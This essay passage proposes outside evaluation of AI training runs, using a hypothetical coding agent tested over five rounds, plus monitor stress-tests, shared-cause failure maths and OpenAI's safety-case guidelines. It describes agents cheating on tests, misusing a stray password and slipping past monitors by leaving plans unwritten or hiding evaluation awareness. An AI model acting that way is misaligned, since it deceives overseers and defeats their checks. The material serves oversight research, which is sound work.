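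Three records stay outside the developer's control. A cloud provider keeps the network log. Transcripts go into write-once storage, which nobody can edit, in the evaluator's account. Before each test, the developer sends the evaluator a fingerprint of the checkpoint, a short code calculated from the weights file. Any change to the weights changes the code, so the evaluator can tell whether the developer later releases the same model that the evaluator tested.

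### The coding agent's five rounds

| Round | What the developer runs | Most useful outside record | What the evaluator tests | Answer sent back | Who may stop the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair tasks with editable test files | Checkpoint fingerprint | The network boundary, then practice and sibling tasks | Full transcripts from the practice tasks | On-call staff or the evaluator |
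| 2 | Repair tasks with locked test files | List of what the grader received | Practice and sibling tasks | A category of fault | On-call staff or the evaluator |
| 3 | The agent retrained on honest examples | Network log | Sibling tasks, and new tasks with stray passwords | Full transcripts, immediately | Either one, and both must agree to a restart |
| 4 | The agent with tighter permissions | Write-once transcripts | The monitor, using planted misconduct | The number and kind of misses | On-call staff or the evaluator |
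| 5 | The version meant for release | Checkpoint fingerprint | The final tasks, once | Pass or fail | Either one, and both must agree to a release |

In round one, the evaluator first tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. It then runs the tasks and finds that the agent cheats on 20 percent of the practice tasks and 20 percent of the sibling tasks. It sends the developer the practice transcripts because the fault is common and new tests for it are easy to write. The developer locks the test files and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and the fingerprint confirms which one.

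In round two, cheating falls to 1 percent on the practice tasks but only to 14 percent on the sibling tasks. The lock has blocked one way of cheating but left most of the model's tendency to cheat. The evaluator reports only the category, "fakes success without editing tests", so the sibling tasks stay usable. The developer's monitor also finds code that recognises the test inputs, and the developer adds examples of honest repairs and admissions of failure. The rate on the sibling tasks then drops to 4 percent, which is good evidence that the correction carried over to tasks the developer had never seen.

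The password the agent uses in round three might work on a real system, so the evaluator immediately sends everything it has. Withholding information to protect the test could leave someone exposed. The network log shows what the agent downloaded. Training resumes only after the evaluator has confirmed that the password no longer works and that the agent can't get around the new permissions. The incident would count even if a control had blocked the download, because an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. thezvi argues for this rule in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

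The monitor raises only a few flags in round four, so the evaluator tests the monitor. It adds 40 transcripts, doctored to show misconduct, to the real ones. The monitor misses six, all of which show cheating with no written plan. The developer can use this result to improve the monitor, as long as it doesn't also use the monitor as a grader.

Round five has no flags, and the evaluator opens the final tasks. If the agent completes all 600 without misconduct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on its rate of misconduct on such tasks. The developer may then give the agent to its own engineers. After a "fail", the developer can train for another round or make a narrower claim about the agent.

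### What each answer costs

The more detailed the feedback, the more it helps the developer and the more it weakens the test. An engineer with a transcript can find the exact line that let the agent cheat, but once the agent is trained on that case, the case is no longer a reliable test. Reporting only that the agent failed keeps the test reliable, though the engineer then has to guess why it failed.

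A developer can't learn much about the tasks from five verdicts of "pass" or "fail", which can form at most 32 different sequences (2⁵). Five answers that each name one of eight categories can reveal more, because they can form 32,768 sequences (8⁵), and a single transcript can contain the whole task.

Disclosure also uses up test tasks. If the evaluator had kept all 1,000 tasks for the final check, a clean result would have put the limit at 0.3 percent instead of 0.5 percent. If the agent failed and the developer demanded the final transcripts, the evaluator would have to replace all 600 tasks, which would take 300 working days at half a day per task.

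The evaluator should therefore disclose a fault when it endangers someone, when tests for it are easy to replace, or when the developer has tried and failed to find the cause from the fault's category. It should withhold tests for rare faults, because they are hard to write and quickly lose their value with use. In its study of automated researchers, Anthropic similarly withheld tests at several levels, but one company held all of them.

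Some failures come from a broken tool, but a verdict without details is hard to challenge. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In this procedure, a second evaluator could review a disputed failure and tell the developer only whether it stands.

### A record of every configuration

A test can be well designed and still run in a faulty environment, as Irregular's customers found. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every evaluation should "leave a receipt", a dated record of the conditions under which it ran. The record would contain:

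- the version of the test environment
- the network rules actually in force
- the permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether the run shared services with other customers
- an identifier for the stored evidence

The commentary would add two rights to the contract. An evaluator that finds a serious defect would have to notify every customer whose runs were exposed to it, even if the defect appeared in someone else's test. A customer could also ask which of its past runs used the faulty configuration. Without a record, the answer may depend on logs that have expired and staff who have moved to other work.

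Suppose the evaluator learns in round five that one version of the coding agent's environment had let the agent read the answers. If the records show that only round two used that version, the evaluator repeats round two's tests and the other results stand. Without records of which rounds used that version, all five rounds are in doubt.

Such a record doesn't show that a run was safe, and it can repeat a mistaken setting. The entry for network rules should therefore report the result of an attempt to connect from inside the sandbox, rather than copy the configuration file.

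### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development as well, including training and fine-tuning. The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 are the closest existing proposal to the procedure above. They would have a developer document its safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

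The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the main technical requirements. People and AI agents review the training data so that training doesn't reward exploits, and graders penalise models that hack their environment. Checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. Transcripts go into write-once storage. The developer also stops work if evaluation awareness rises above a set level. This is the weakest requirement, because a model can stay below that level by no longer writing down that it suspects a test.

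A priority alert would page the person on call and automatically pause the run. In August, OpenAI already told its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. An automatic pause is safer because it happens without waiting for staff to decide, and they made the wrong decision in June.

Under the guidelines, automated graders don't see the chain of thought, so training can't directly reward a model for hiding its plans there. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a community post about an OpenAI notice of 7 May 2026, says that some runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, had fed the chain of thought into the reward despite the company's policy. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor, and it asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review the problem.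 Because a developer can break this rule by accident, the coding agent's round-two record lists what the grader actually received.

thezvi proposes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the case, and that the board and technical staff have vetoes. OpenAI asks for written dissents in its guidelines, which helps protect against a group that has already made up its mind. But all three approvers work for the company that wants the run to continue.

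By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In an announcement that thezvi quotes, it described its new outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Such an assessment can inform the three approvers, but they can still approve a run against the evaluator's advice. The guidelines also apply only until the end of reinforcement learning, so the coding agent would need a separate safety case before anyone used it.

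### When all the checks fail together

The coding agent passes through several checks. Suppose three of them miss a serious fault with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃. The probability that all three miss it can be calculated as m₁m₂m₃ only if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, with a miss rate of 10 percent each, the probability is 0.1 percent.

Now let c be the probability that one shared cause defeats all three. The chance that they all miss becomes

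c + (1 − c)m₁m₂m₃.

With c = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times the figure for unrelated mistakes. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured c for a real set of monitors.

| Change to the checks | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Halve every miss rate | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 10% | 5.0% |
| Halve the shared cause c | 2.6% |

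A developer with these numbers would gain a great deal by making its existing monitors less alike, but almost nothing by improving them or adding more. Adding layers often leaves the shared cause of failure in place. OpenAI now uses separate AI investigators for security and alignment, according to NDTV Profit. They look for different things, but the same company builds both and decides where they run.

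The chain of thought is probably the most important shared cause, because so many checks rely on reading it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators of how long checks can keep relying on it. One is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text and with some design changes. The other is how well a model controls what it writes, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way. If so, c will rise with each generation, even if every monitor keeps its score on today's models.

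The checks on the coding agent should therefore use different evidence. One can involve reading the transcripts, another searching the cloud provider's network log, and a third running the finished repairs against hidden tests without reading anything the agent wrote. An agent that recognises the sandbox could still pass all three by behaving well there.

An evaluator can roughly estimate c by planting doctored runs. If eight of 200 planted runs get past all three checks, c is about 4 percent. Only one in a thousand would get past if the checks' mistakes were unrelated. The estimate covers only cheats that people thought of planting, so it is probably too low.

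### What has been tried

| Part of the procedure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find a fault, pause, build new tests from it, resume | OpenAI did this with its long-running model |
| Hold the largest run until smaller ones look safe | OpenAI did this in August |
| Outsiders attack the monitors | METR did this at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
| Outsiders examine training while it continues | OpenAI has signed agreements, and reports are still to come |
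| Outsiders confirm repairs | Charnock and colleagues recommend it, but the evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot had not done so |
| Tests with different levels of feedback | Anthropic used them internally, but an outside holder is only a proposal |
| Write-once transcripts | OpenAI recommends them |
| A configuration record for every run | SC Media carries the proposal |
| An evaluator who can stop the next round | Only proposed |

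### Delay under competition

The procedure takes time, and a rival might skip it. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

Good scheduling can keep the outside tests from adding much time. Suppose each of the first four checks takes three working days and the final one takes five. If development waited for every check, they would add 17 days. But the developer can repair graders and collect training data while the evaluator tests the last checkpoint, so only the final check has to delay development. OpenAI stopped for two weeks in summer and 11 days in autumn, and still released a new flagship model in November.

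Continuing has drawbacks too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as the Reuters journalist Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A company will find it harder to accept a week's delay if its competitors accept none. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants common thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards work, because a company that slows down alone can fall behind. The proposal does not specify the exact thresholds. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says his company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds its record more mixed. A shared rule would be more dependable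 than either company's restraint. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027 that could write such a rule.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the opposite complaint, that blocking dangerous releases may slow AI development too late. Stopping between training rounds partly answers this objection, because it happens before there is a product to release. It does not address another of his worries, that thieves could steal a company's research and misuse it.

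### The security risk of admitting outsiders

Every evaluator inside the company is another person who could leak its secrets or have a password stolen. Working on site limits what evaluators can take home, but Charnock and colleagues expect them to see more sensitive material there, sometimes by accident.

The procedure reduces this risk by dividing the work. The people who write and run the hidden tasks don't need the source code, the architecture or the training data. Someone who broke into their systems could steal the tests, which would be a serious loss but wouldn't help anyone copy the model. Only the few evaluators who check what training rewarded need deeper access, and they can work on the developer's devices.

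The sealed machine adds a different risk because it runs a capable model where the developer can't monitor it. It needs the same isolation as any other sandbox, and the developer should be free to attack its boundary before the evaluator loads any tasks.

### Too few evaluators

If two people spend three days on each of the four routine checks and four people spend five days on the final one, the five rounds take 44 working days of staff time. A team of six, like the one Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI, could do that for one model. Writing the 1,000 tasks would take another 500 days, so there is a greater shortage of tests than of people to run them.

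Evaluators could use the same tasks at several developers, but a leak at one company would spoil the test for all of them, and a defect in the tasks would affect every result. Language models can draft tasks more cheaply, but the model under test may easily recognise the style of those tasks. For the foreseeable future, the full procedure makes sense only for the largest training runs and the most dangerous abilities.

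Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels, combining organisations with different expertise, and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. These steps would help maintain standards as the field grows, but they would take time to produce experienced people, whom several developers want now.

### Evaluators who cannot stop anything

An evaluator that can't stop a run may only endorse a decision the company has already made. Westover discusses an arrangement in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing, and can resume only after dealing with their concerns. He expects this to fail in practice because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as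 before with the auditors' approval.

This objection is strong against asking evaluators whether a model is safe, but weaker against conditions that both sides set beforehand and anyone can check. For example, the coding agent's next round could stop automatically if a record is missing, the sandbox can reach the internet, or cheating is much more common on the sibling tasks than on the practice tasks. A model could meet every condition and still be dangerous, so the evaluator shouldn't present meeting them as proof of safety.

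The contract could let the evaluator stop a run for 72 hours over anything the conditions don't cover. If the two sides still disagreed, the dispute would go to a body above the managers, such as the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns to either body, and would also have the developer publish which of the evaluator's recommendations it intends to adopt. This would leave a public record of the evaluator's warning even if it lost the dispute.

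A company can still decline to renew the contract, so only a law could permanently secure the evaluator's power to stop a run. Writing the technical conditions for stopping into that law would be a mistake while experts disagree about them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and note that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. The law could instead guarantee an accredited evaluator's right to pause a run and leave the conditions to a standards body that can revise them as models change.
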